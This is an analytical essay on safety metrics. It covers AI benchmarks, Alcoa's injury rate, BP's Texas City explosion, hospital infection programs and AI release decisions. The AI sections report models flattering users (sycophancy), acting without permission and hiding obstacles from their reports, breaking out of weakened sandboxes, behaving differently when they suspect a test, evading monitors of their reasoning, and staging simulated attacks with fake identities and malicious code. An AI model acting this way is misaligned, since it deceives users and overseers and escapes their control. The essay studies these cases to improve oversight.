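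METR's time horizon is a weaker guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published from their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated those horizons from another index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from the estimate. But METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, unlike much of the work inside a company.

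METR has extended the metric and also relies on other evidence. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task required models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

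METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and based its main conclusion on a single task about training a small language model, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with a researcher. This evidence may be more informative for such a capable model, but outsiders can't recompute it, and much of it depends on the developer's cooperation.

### How quickly a hard test gets used up

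According to the newsletter Understanding AI, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. MMLU's main author helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% when that test came out in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, seemed much further from saturation. It measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

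The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold in a little over a year, from 0.026 to 0.70. At that pace, the best score would pass 90% around September 2027. This projection is rough because it rests on only two results, and Anthropic measured the second on its own model. Disagreement among the judges could also keep scores below 90%. For now, the test still separates models well, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

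A benchmark can also saturate before models master what it is meant to measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capability.

If a hard test stays useful for only about two years, a company that spends one of them negotiating weights and definitions loses half of the test's useful life. This favors simple metrics much more in AI than in workplace safety, where the same injury rate can stay informative for decades. The short lifespan also makes it important to have the next test ready early. OpenAI could recommend SWE-bench Pro on the day it gave up SWE-bench Verified, but METR did not have longer tasks ready when its time horizon measurement passed 16 hours.

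## Case histories from industry and hospitals

A case history follows one organization closely, so it can show who read a safety metric and what they did next, which adoption records can't. But most case histories are about organizations with striking results, and few include a similar organization for comparison.

### Alcoa's lost-workday rate

Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the aluminum producer Alcoa in 1987 and made the lost-workday rate the company's first measure. Alcoa (2003) defines it as the number of injuries that led to missed workdays per 200,000 hours worked. It is narrower than TRIR, which also counts injuries that need medical treatment but don't lead to missed workdays.

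According to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001), Alcoa's safety director told O'Neill that the company's rates were already below the industry average. O'Neill answered that the only legitimate goal was zero, because any other target would require somebody to volunteer to get hurt.

O'Neill paired the number with several routines. The heads of Alcoa's 26 business units had to phone him personally after every lost-workday case. Managers had to fix hazards the same day, without waiting for next year's budget. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) adds that plants had to post every injury within 24 hours, with its causes, the corrective action and the injured worker's name. Alcoa's lawyers feared lawsuits over the names, so O'Neill offered to pay any damages himself, and he says nobody sued.

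O'Neill also gave workers his home phone number. A worker in Tennessee called late one night because part of a conveyor had broken and the crew was carrying 600-pound ingots by hand. O'Neill phoned the plant manager, who called back around 4 a.m. to say the conveyor was repaired.

Sources differ on how far the rate fell. The graph O'Neill showed in March 2001 ran from 1.86 in 1987 to 0.14 in February 2001, while EHS Today gives 0.23 for the end of his 13 years at Alcoa. Both can be right, because O'Neill retired in 2000, before the lower figure was recorded. During his tenure the rate therefore fell from 1.86 to about 0.2, or from 186 lost-workday injuries a year per 10,000 full-time workers to about 20.

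### How well the Alcoa story holds up

Most of these details come from O'Neill's own speeches, and later writers tend to admire him. One of them, former OSHA head David Michaels, writes in *How Workplace Safety Improves Performance* (2024) that O'Neill had Alcoa's injury rate posted on its website in real time. But Alcoa only announced this in September 2003, after O'Neill had retired.

Alcoa's announcement reports nearly 600 fewer lost-workday injuries so far in 2003 than in 1992, but its other figures imply that Alcoa had only about 350 such injuries in all of 1992, among about 43,000 employees. The 600 is closer to the number of additional injuries that Alcoa's much larger 2003 workforce would have had at the 1992 rate.

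Alcoa's injury rate had probably more than halved before its computer system for reporting injuries in real time was fully running, though O'Neill credits that system with much of the improvement. Alcoa dates real-time access to about 1993 and says its 2003 rate of 0.121 was 85% below the 1992 rate, which must then have been about 0.8. The phone calls and repairs may have mattered more than the system.

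US injury rates were also falling. The national recordable rate that Baxter cites fell by about 3% a year on average between 1972 and 2018. At that pace, Alcoa's rate would have fallen from 1.86 to about 1.27 by 2000. The comparison is rough because the national figure covers more kinds of injury and didn't fall evenly, but the general trend probably explains a small part of the fall in Alcoa's rate.

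Changes in which plants Alcoa owned could explain some of the rest. The company had 486 locations in 2003, 345 of them added since 1992. If the new plants did less dangerous work than the old ones, buying them lowered the rate without making any worker safer.

O'Neill's routines also gave managers a reason to keep cases out of the count. A vice president who dreads phoning the chief executive can have an injured worker put on light duties the next morning so that no workday is lost. Workers could report this by calling O'Neill at home, and Michaels says O'Neill publicly penalized managers who failed to report safety problems. But none of these accounts includes Alcoa's yearly deaths or total recordable injuries, which would help show whether serious harm fell as fast as the rate.

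Alcoa probably did become much safer. It is harder to tell how much the metric contributed, because O'Neill changed the goal, the reporting and the repair budget together, and there is no comparison company. A chief executive who gets conveyors fixed overnight might have done as well with a different metric. O'Neill said that managing numbers feels different from dealing with people who have been hurt, which is why he wanted the names of the injured.

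### What BP's managers saw at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which exploded. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after former Secretary of State James Baker, distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and equipment failures that can lead to fires and explosions. A corroded pipe doesn't affect the injury rate until it bursts, so a refinery can have a low injury rate for years while its equipment gets more dangerous.

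Before the explosion, BP mainly used injury rates to judge process safety at its US refineries. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, and that this gave the company false confidence. It added that BP "was not alone in this practice".

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes what managers at BP's Texas City refinery knew in the months before the explosion. In July 2004 the refinery reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to BP's visiting global head of refining. In August the site's process-safety manager told plant managers that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process-safety incidents that year. In November the refinery's leaders showed supervisors a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work", with photos of the 23 workers killed there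 since 1974.

Consultants then surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. The consultants found that managers paid more attention to individual safety because it counted for or against them while they were in the job, whereas the consequences of neglected equipment might come after someone else had taken over. A site plan dated March 15, 2005 warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

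BP's records contained better warnings than the injury rate. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. Chance is very unlikely to explain a rise that large, although better reporting may account for part of it. Over the same period, the site's completion rate for process-safety tasks fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The process-safety manager said the rate had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift when pay depends on only part of the work, though budget pressure and unplanned shutdowns could also have caused the decline.

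### The case for measuring properly first

Texas City is the strongest case for checking that a metric is sound before using it to guide decisions. The injury rate there was easy to understand and improving. BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining said that executives had considered further intervention at Texas City but did not act because injury rates had improved. Starting with a simple metric and refining it later would not have helped, since a record-low injury rate gave nobody a reason to look for a better metric.

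The regulator also overlooked process safety. In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, a Chemical Safety Board investigator says that OSHA focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The agency conducted only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

But BP didn't need a sophisticated metric. It already had a yearly count of leaks, which is as simple as a count of injuries. BP lacked a metric with construct validity for explosions, and executives who acted on it. Part of the trouble was that BP combined figures as it passed them upward, so reports at the level above the refineries no longer showed each site separately. Executives did hear some of the bad news in other ways. For instance, a presentation at a September 2004 meeting classed Texas City as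 high risk.

Severity weights might have helped a little. Three people died at the refinery in 2004. An unweighted rate counts each death as one case, but under the National Academies' weights the three would count as much as 81 injuries that needed only medical treatment. If the index covered contractors, it would have been hard to call 2004 a good year. But the executives already knew about the deaths, and the refinery responded mostly by telling workers to follow the rules. A weighted index could have led to more instructions of that kind.

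The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP appoint a director with expertise in process safety, improve its incident reporting and use new indicators. The Baker Panel made ten recommendations, including closer monitoring by BP's board. The industry later agreed on standard process-safety indicators.

Investigators who know that a plant exploded will look for warnings and find them. The documents from 2004 and early 2005 are fairly good protection against this kind of hindsight because they were written before the explosion. But they aren't evidence of how reliable the warnings were. The panel found serious process-safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, most of which had no comparable disaster.

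### One infection rate in Michigan

A central venous catheter is a thin tube that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids, but it can let bacteria into the blood. Hospitals measure the resulting infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. An intensive care unit with ten catheterized patients every day has 3,650 catheter-days a year, so ten infections in that year would give it a rate of 2.7.

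The Michigan Keystone project used this rate in 103 intensive care units that volunteered. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) reports that the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 in 18 months. The median, which is much less sensitive to a few very bad units, fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

Along with tracking their infection rate, units adopted a checklist of five practices, such as washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Nurses watched doctors insert catheters and could stop any who skipped a step. Each hospital received its own rate next to anonymous figures for the whole group, and the project didn't publish these figures. Many units put up posters that counted the weeks since their last infection. If a unit failed to send data, the project's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive.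 They asked the unit to withdraw if the data still didn't arrive, though no hospital withdrew.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues think the comparison mattered because many clinicians had regarded these infections as a normal part of intensive care, which was harder to believe once they saw that other units had almost none. This is plausible, but two of the five authors had led the project, and the team worked out the explanation afterwards, without having observed the units.

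The evidence that infections fell is stronger than the evidence on why. The original study had no control group and relied on the hospitals' own reports. But *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites two later studies with controls. In one, deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others nearby, though deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. In the other, a randomized trial outside Michigan, hospitals that used the program reduced infections faster than the existing trend.

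### England's attempt to match it

From April 2009 to March 2011, an English government agency ran a similar program called Matching Michigan in more than 200 intensive care units. The average rate in the first group of adult units was 3.7 at the start. By the end, the rate for all adult units was 1.48, close to Michigan's 1.4.

It isn't clear that the program caused this. Units joined in four groups, and infections fell as fast in the groups still waiting as in those already taking part. Infections caught outside intensive care, which the program didn't target, fell just as quickly. *Generalisability and Cost-Impact of Antibiotic-Impregnated Central Venous Catheters* also found that risk-adjusted bloodstream infections in children's intensive care units in England had declined steadily since 2003. Some waiting units may have started early because they had heard about the program, which would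 hide part of its effect. Still, there is no good evidence that the program made infections fall faster than they already were.

England had less to gain from the program than Michigan. The health department had promoted almost the same practices since 2007, and many staff saw the program as one more order from above. Researchers who visited 17 of the units found that the program had transformed one and boosted existing efforts in five. In the other 11, staff said little of what they did was because of the program, and often the only visible response was to set up data collection.

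The same infection measure had very different effects from one unit to the next. Staff in the transformed unit discovered that their patients had far more infections than they had thought. A determined senior doctor used the figures to change how everyone inserted catheters, and recorded infections later fell to zero. Staff in some of the 11 units dismissed high rates as bad data, while staff in others took low rates as proof that nothing needed to change.

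A low monthly rate was weak evidence that a unit was better than average at preventing infections, because almost two thirds of units reported none in any given month. A unit with 300 catheter-days a month and a true rate of 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days would average 0.44 infections a month and have none in about 64% of months. At twice that rate, it would still have none in about 41% of months.

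### Counting the same infections differently

To find out how units arrived at their numbers, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) spent about 855 hours observing the 17 units and interviewed 93 people there, plus 29 others by telephone. All the units had received the same definitions but applied them differently.

One reason, according to Dixon-Woods's *What counts?*, was that the program accepted two standards of proof. The looser one required a single positive sample and a doctor's judgement that the catheter was the source. The stricter one required matching bacteria in two samples, one from the catheter and one from elsewhere in the body. Many laboratories weren't equipped for the stricter standard, so most reported infections relied on a doctor's judgement. Doctors also differed in how often they sent samples, and a unit that tests less finds fewer infections.

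Units also disagreed about which patients to include. Some left out those at low risk, such as people who had a catheter for only a few hours after heart surgery. Others left out unusual cases, such as patients with several catheters after complex operations. An invented example shows how much this can matter for one unit with the same patients and the same care:

| Patients counted | Infections | Catheter-days | Rate per 1,000 |
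|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 2,500 | 2.0 |
| All except low-risk patients | 5 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| All except complex cases | 3 | 2,200 | 1.4 |

Dixon-Woods and colleagues found very little deliberate manipulation and called the variation "largely artless rather than artful", but reporting to outsiders had some influence. In Infection Control Today's *Research Highlights Variable Methods of Reporting Central Line Infections* (2012), Dixon-Woods says that doctors would treat a patient for a suspected catheter infection but wanted better evidence before they reported one. The statistics therefore left out some suspected infections that doctors had treated.

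These differences also weaken the comparison with Michigan in the program's name. The Michigan program had asked infection specialists from outside the intensive care units to report the rates, while English units chose their own methods. The rates of 1.48 and 1.4 may be similar partly by coincidence, because infections were counted differently.

### What this means for improvement and penalties

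Dixon-Woods considers the reported rates probably unsuitable for league tables or financial sanctions, because a hospital could lose money for testing more thoroughly than its neighbor. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) likewise urges caution about tying incentives and penalties to such figures. (The foundation, a British charity, paid for the research.)

For data used to guide improvement, the researchers advise designing collection carefully, keeping the burden small and producing figures that clinicians believe. A unit can track its own infection rate without using the same method as other units, but if its doctors gradually require more proof before reporting an infection, the rate will fall without any change in care.

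The finding also affects the choice of remedy, because auditors who look for cheats won't correct honest differences in laboratory methods, whereas shared rules and equipment might. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, England set up a body in 2011 to create a standardized national system, in response to the variation during Matching Michigan. In this case, an organization started with a rough measure and soon began refining it.

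The absence of gaming offers limited reassurance. The program's organizers had promised to use the data only for learning, so units had little to gain by cheating, even if some staff doubted the promise. If hospitals had faced fines, the researchers might have found more manipulation. People who manipulate figures also tend to hide it from observers.

### Using a number to start action or to avoid it

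Alcoa and BP used similar injury figures in opposite ways. Alcoa responded to each injury with a phone call, an investigation and a repair, while BP took a low injury rate as a reason to leave a dangerous refinery as it was. Intensive care units differed similarly. One changed its practices after it found a high rate, and others concluded from low rates that they had no problem.

A crude metric is much safer for the first use. An injury or infection is evidence that something went wrong, even if the count is incomplete. A month without one may reflect luck, missing reports or a danger that the metric doesn't cover. Michaels makes this last point about injury rates and catastrophes, using another example from BP. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, company executives were on the drilling rig to give its workers an award for their low injury rate.

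The Michigan project also benefited from a rate that measured the harm it aimed to prevent, and from staff who knew how to prevent it. Alcoa's rate came close to measuring what the company wanted to prevent, injury to workers, but nothing in O'Neill's account shows that it would have indicated the risk of an explosion any better than BP's did.

These cases can't show how often simple metrics succeed. People tell Alcoa's story because its injury rate fell and its profits rose, and investigators studied the Texas City refinery because it exploded. Other companies also made the mistake of judging process safety by injury rates, but refineries that did so without having an accident rarely become case histories. To estimate how often a low injury rate coexists with poor process safety, researchers would need the records of many refineries, including those without accidents.

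A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Texas City is enough to show that a refinery with a falling injury rate may be unsafe. Alcoa is weaker evidence that a crude injury rate can be part of a large and lasting improvement, because nobody independent seems to have checked the company's records.

England's program is a better guide to what an ordinary organization can expect. Nearly all English intensive care units took part, whether or not they were likely to succeed, and the groups that joined later served as a comparison. Dixon-Woods and colleagues note that early successes in health care improvement are often hard to repeat. A company that adopts Alcoa's metric without a chief executive who answers the phone at night may well end up like the 11 English units that set up data collection and changed little else.

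## What has moved AI companies

Investigators could read BP's internal slides and interview its workers, but most of what outsiders know about release decisions at AI companies comes from the companies' own statements and interviews with their executives. These sources rarely show which results a company left out or who disagreed with a decision. Companies also have little reason to describe a close call that nobody outside noticed.

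### The flattering model that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

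OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks an update made its model more sycophantic. During training, a set of reward signals rates the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give highly rated ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

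Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The company released the model because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

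The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model trained this way will tend to score well whether or not its answers are good for people. A more precise estimate of user approval would have had the same problem. A simple count of how often the model endorsed a bad idea would probably have been more useful.

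OpenAI then changed its release checks. It had used its tests for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) more to track progress than to block releases. It now promised to block releases over such behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers.

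The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they have doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem, and a rule that lets impressions block a release will cause many needless delays. The account shows that user ratings helped persuade OpenAI to release the model, since the company had no obvious reason to invent its own mistake.

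### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the kind of behaviour it had promised would block a release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was due in October and was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

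The public record doesn't show whether a numerical threshold decided the matter. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), which suggests that OpenAI had a standard in mind. Test results clearly played a part, since the two regressions showed up in evaluations, but the published statements include neither the scores nor the bar. Jain also said the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely, which sounds more like a judgement about the results as a whole. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story, relies on Zeff's reporting in the Wall Street Journal and doesn't settle the question.

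OpenAI has thresholds for alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it. In its account of developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it raised these thresholds after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-6 Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a numerical test of this kind, or OpenAI's leaders may have weighed several results. The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks, so a single alarming event can change what a company does without any metric.

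The rules are clearer for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its safety testing of GPT-6 Astra and paused some internal work because it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at the critical level even during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The threshold led OpenAI to act, but people still had to judge whether the test results came close enough to it.

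### What the next release suggests about the bar

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work.

That is also a regression in honesty, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Unless the company has since changed its rules, doing worse than its predecessor on a single test isn't enough to block a model's release. GPT-6.1 Astra's regressions may have been larger, or the combination of dishonesty and unauthorized action may have been the deciding factor. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the two models' scores side by side.

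When tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart had become easier to jailbreak, OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests they refuse, without cancelling a release. The company probably makes many corrections like this before a release, and outsiders hear about only some of them. Cancelled releases are therefore a poor guide to how often test scores influence a company.

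*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) argues that OpenAI was right to cancel the model but shouldn't be the one making that decision, because companies have strong financial reasons to release the best model first and competitors may be less careful. The cancellation came the day before OpenAI's developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic, so it probably hurt the company commercially. This makes it better evidence of concern about safety than a statement of principle would be. But OpenAI lost only a release date and kept most of the work, since it plans to build future models on the same base model.

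### Transparency scores that rose and fell

Outside organizations also score AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as the sources of their training data. This is a simple metric, but it measures openness, not safety.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. The set of companies also changed each time, but six were in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

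| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Average of the six companies scored every time | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The rise in 2024 partly reflects a real change in conduct. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024) found that companies used this process to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. As with the hospitals in Wisconsin, the prospect of a public score seems to have prompted action. But submitting a report is much easier than preventing hemorrhages, and a company can disclose a risky practice without changing it.

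About 11 of the 17 points in the later fall came from a change in which companies were included. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only six points on average, from 55 to 49. The five that dropped out had averaged 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22.

Even the remaining six points reflect both changes in company conduct and changes in the index's rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use their models and how companies monitor that use, so a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. But new rules alone can't easily explain why companies' scores moved so far in opposite directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Meta had published a long technical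 paper with its Llama 2 model but released Llama 4 without one, so at least part of its fall probably reflects reduced disclosure.

The researchers could separate the effect of the new indicators from changes at the companies by scoring each company under both the old and the new indicators for one year. The difference between the two scores would come from the indicators, and the rest of the change in a company's score from the company.

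### Letter grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training powerful AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts reviews evidence on each company and grades it in six areas, and the institute combines these into a single letter. These are the overall grades in the first three editions:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
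|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu (later Z.ai) | D | F | D |

Five of the six companies ended with a higher grade than they started with, but the number of indicators went from 42 to 33 and then to 35, and the panel changed too. Zhipu fell to an F and recovered within a year. Unless its practices got much worse and then better again, this suggests that changes in scoring can shift a company's grade by a whole letter, so a rise of half a letter is weak evidence of safer conduct.

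Outsiders can't recompute the letter grades, because the grades depend on the experts' judgement. A single overall grade also hides large differences between areas. In July 2025, no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, even though Anthropic's overall grade was a C+.

It is also hard to find a decision that the grades caused. By July 2025, OpenAI had published its full whistleblower policy, which counted in its favour. According to the institute's own report, it did so only after the media exposed restrictive terms in its agreements with staff, so press coverage explains the change better than the index does.

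### When a model suspects a test

The failure rate in a company's own safety tests can fall much faster than the grades it gets from outsiders rise. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

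Anyone can see that 3.1% is better than 39%, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate test described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

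By a rough calculation, suspicion of being tested could in principle explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and otherwise behaves as Mythos 5 did in the same scenarios. It would need to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to produce that fall, because 8% of 39% is 3.1%. The British figure is higher, at 96%.

There are good reasons to doubt that suspicion of being tested explains the low rate. A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently, and the 96% comes from other scenarios. Opus 5.5 had almost the same low rate, although it apparently voiced suspicion less often. The fall from 39% is probably partly a real improvement, but nobody can tell from these rates how large the improvement would be in ordinary use. Anthropic could compare scenarios where the model voiced suspicion with those where it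 didn't, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for users, did so 48% of the time. But Jackson cites simulations by the UK institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation but attacked anyway, so awareness of a test doesn't always make a model behave better.

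The two results point in opposite directions but don't contradict each other, because the tests posed different tasks. A buyer who saw only the first would think the new model was safer in every respect. A report of a 0% score should also include the number of attempts. If a model goes through 100 attempts without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3%.

Neither company has shown that its headline rate determined a release decision. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 to be low, and the 3.1% rate supports that judgement, but the judgement also depended on other evidence. A company may quote a rate because the people who approved the model found it persuasive, or because it looks good in an announcement.

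### Safety problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argues that good results on visible problems can even be harmful. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or easy to overlook. The argument runs as follows:

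1. Leaders are unlikely to release a model, or to allow its release, while they can see an unsolved problem.
2. They may well release it while a problem that they don't understand remains unsolved.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones.
4. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

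Suppose that a visible problem will take two years to solve and a hidden one five. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in one year, the company releases its model a year earlier, after one year of work on the hidden problem instead of two. If the same researchers convince leaders that the hidden problem is serious, the release waits for the full five years. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

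John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that he worried less about false confidence than about fixes for visible problems, which often make hidden problems worse. His main example was training on human feedback. The GPT-4o update fits this concern, since rewarding answers that users liked also produced flattery, which OpenAI's tests didn't detect. Another commenter doubted that understanding is the obstacle, and argued that the people who build AI would not use a solution even if they were given one.

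Much depends on whether leaders really wait to release a model until its visible problems are solved. If competition would force the company in the example to release after one year regardless, solving the visible problem by then makes the model safer without losing any time. Recent decisions at OpenAI provide mixed evidence. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems found in testing, as Dai's first step predicts. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra knowing that the model had become more likely to omit obstacles from its reports and, in some tests, better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning.

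Work on a visible problem can also help with hidden ones. For example, a better method for detecting deception might reveal a kind that nobody had thought to look for. Dai's conclusion is strongest for work that improves a score without helping anyone find new problems.

A simple number is one of the easiest ways to make a problem visible to an executive. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before April 2025, but they had no test for it and so no result to weigh against the favourable user ratings. A sycophancy rate could have given the testers' unease some weight in the release decision. Once a company has such a rate, though, its leaders take a low value as a sign that they can go ahead, so an error in the test can do more damage than when nobody relied on the number.

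## How a simple metric becomes hard to replace

A metric that many decisions depend on can stay in use long after people stop trusting it. One example is TRIR, whose definition of a recordable injury goes back to the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. According to Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, nobody explicitly intended the rate for comparing companies. Clients now use it to choose contractors, and companies use it to set managers' bonuses and report to investors.

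A metric can last because it works, so long use doesn't prove lock-in. Lock-in is more likely when people keep a metric they think is poor. Occupational Health & Safety's *When Safety Metrics Become the Work* cites a 2026 survey in which more than three quarters of safety leaders said their metrics reflected the causes of serious harm only partly or not at all. Their teams still put great effort into reporting these metrics. A safety-software company that could benefit from such dissatisfaction helped produce the survey.

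### What comes to depend on the number

A company that has counted injuries the same way for decades can compare this year's figures with any earlier year's and with its competitors'. The Construction Industry Institute still collects its members' injury figures using OSHA's definitions. A new metric has no such history. INGAA's *Implementation of Standardized Leading Safety Indicators in Contractor Safety Management Programs* (2024), a guide for the US gas pipeline industry, recommends judging bidders on their previous three years, so a contractor that adopts a new measure today has to wait three years for a full record.

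Contracts and bonuses make a metric harder to replace. Pipeline companies screen contractors through online platforms, and INGAA reports that the two most common ones base about 30% of a contractor's score on safety figures, usually including TRIR. In the survey of 72 companies in the *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report* (Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues, 2025), 24 tied pay to safety metrics, and 21 of those used TRIR. Replacing TRIR means renegotiating each of these arrangements, and a manager who reliably earns a bonus under it has little reason to agree.

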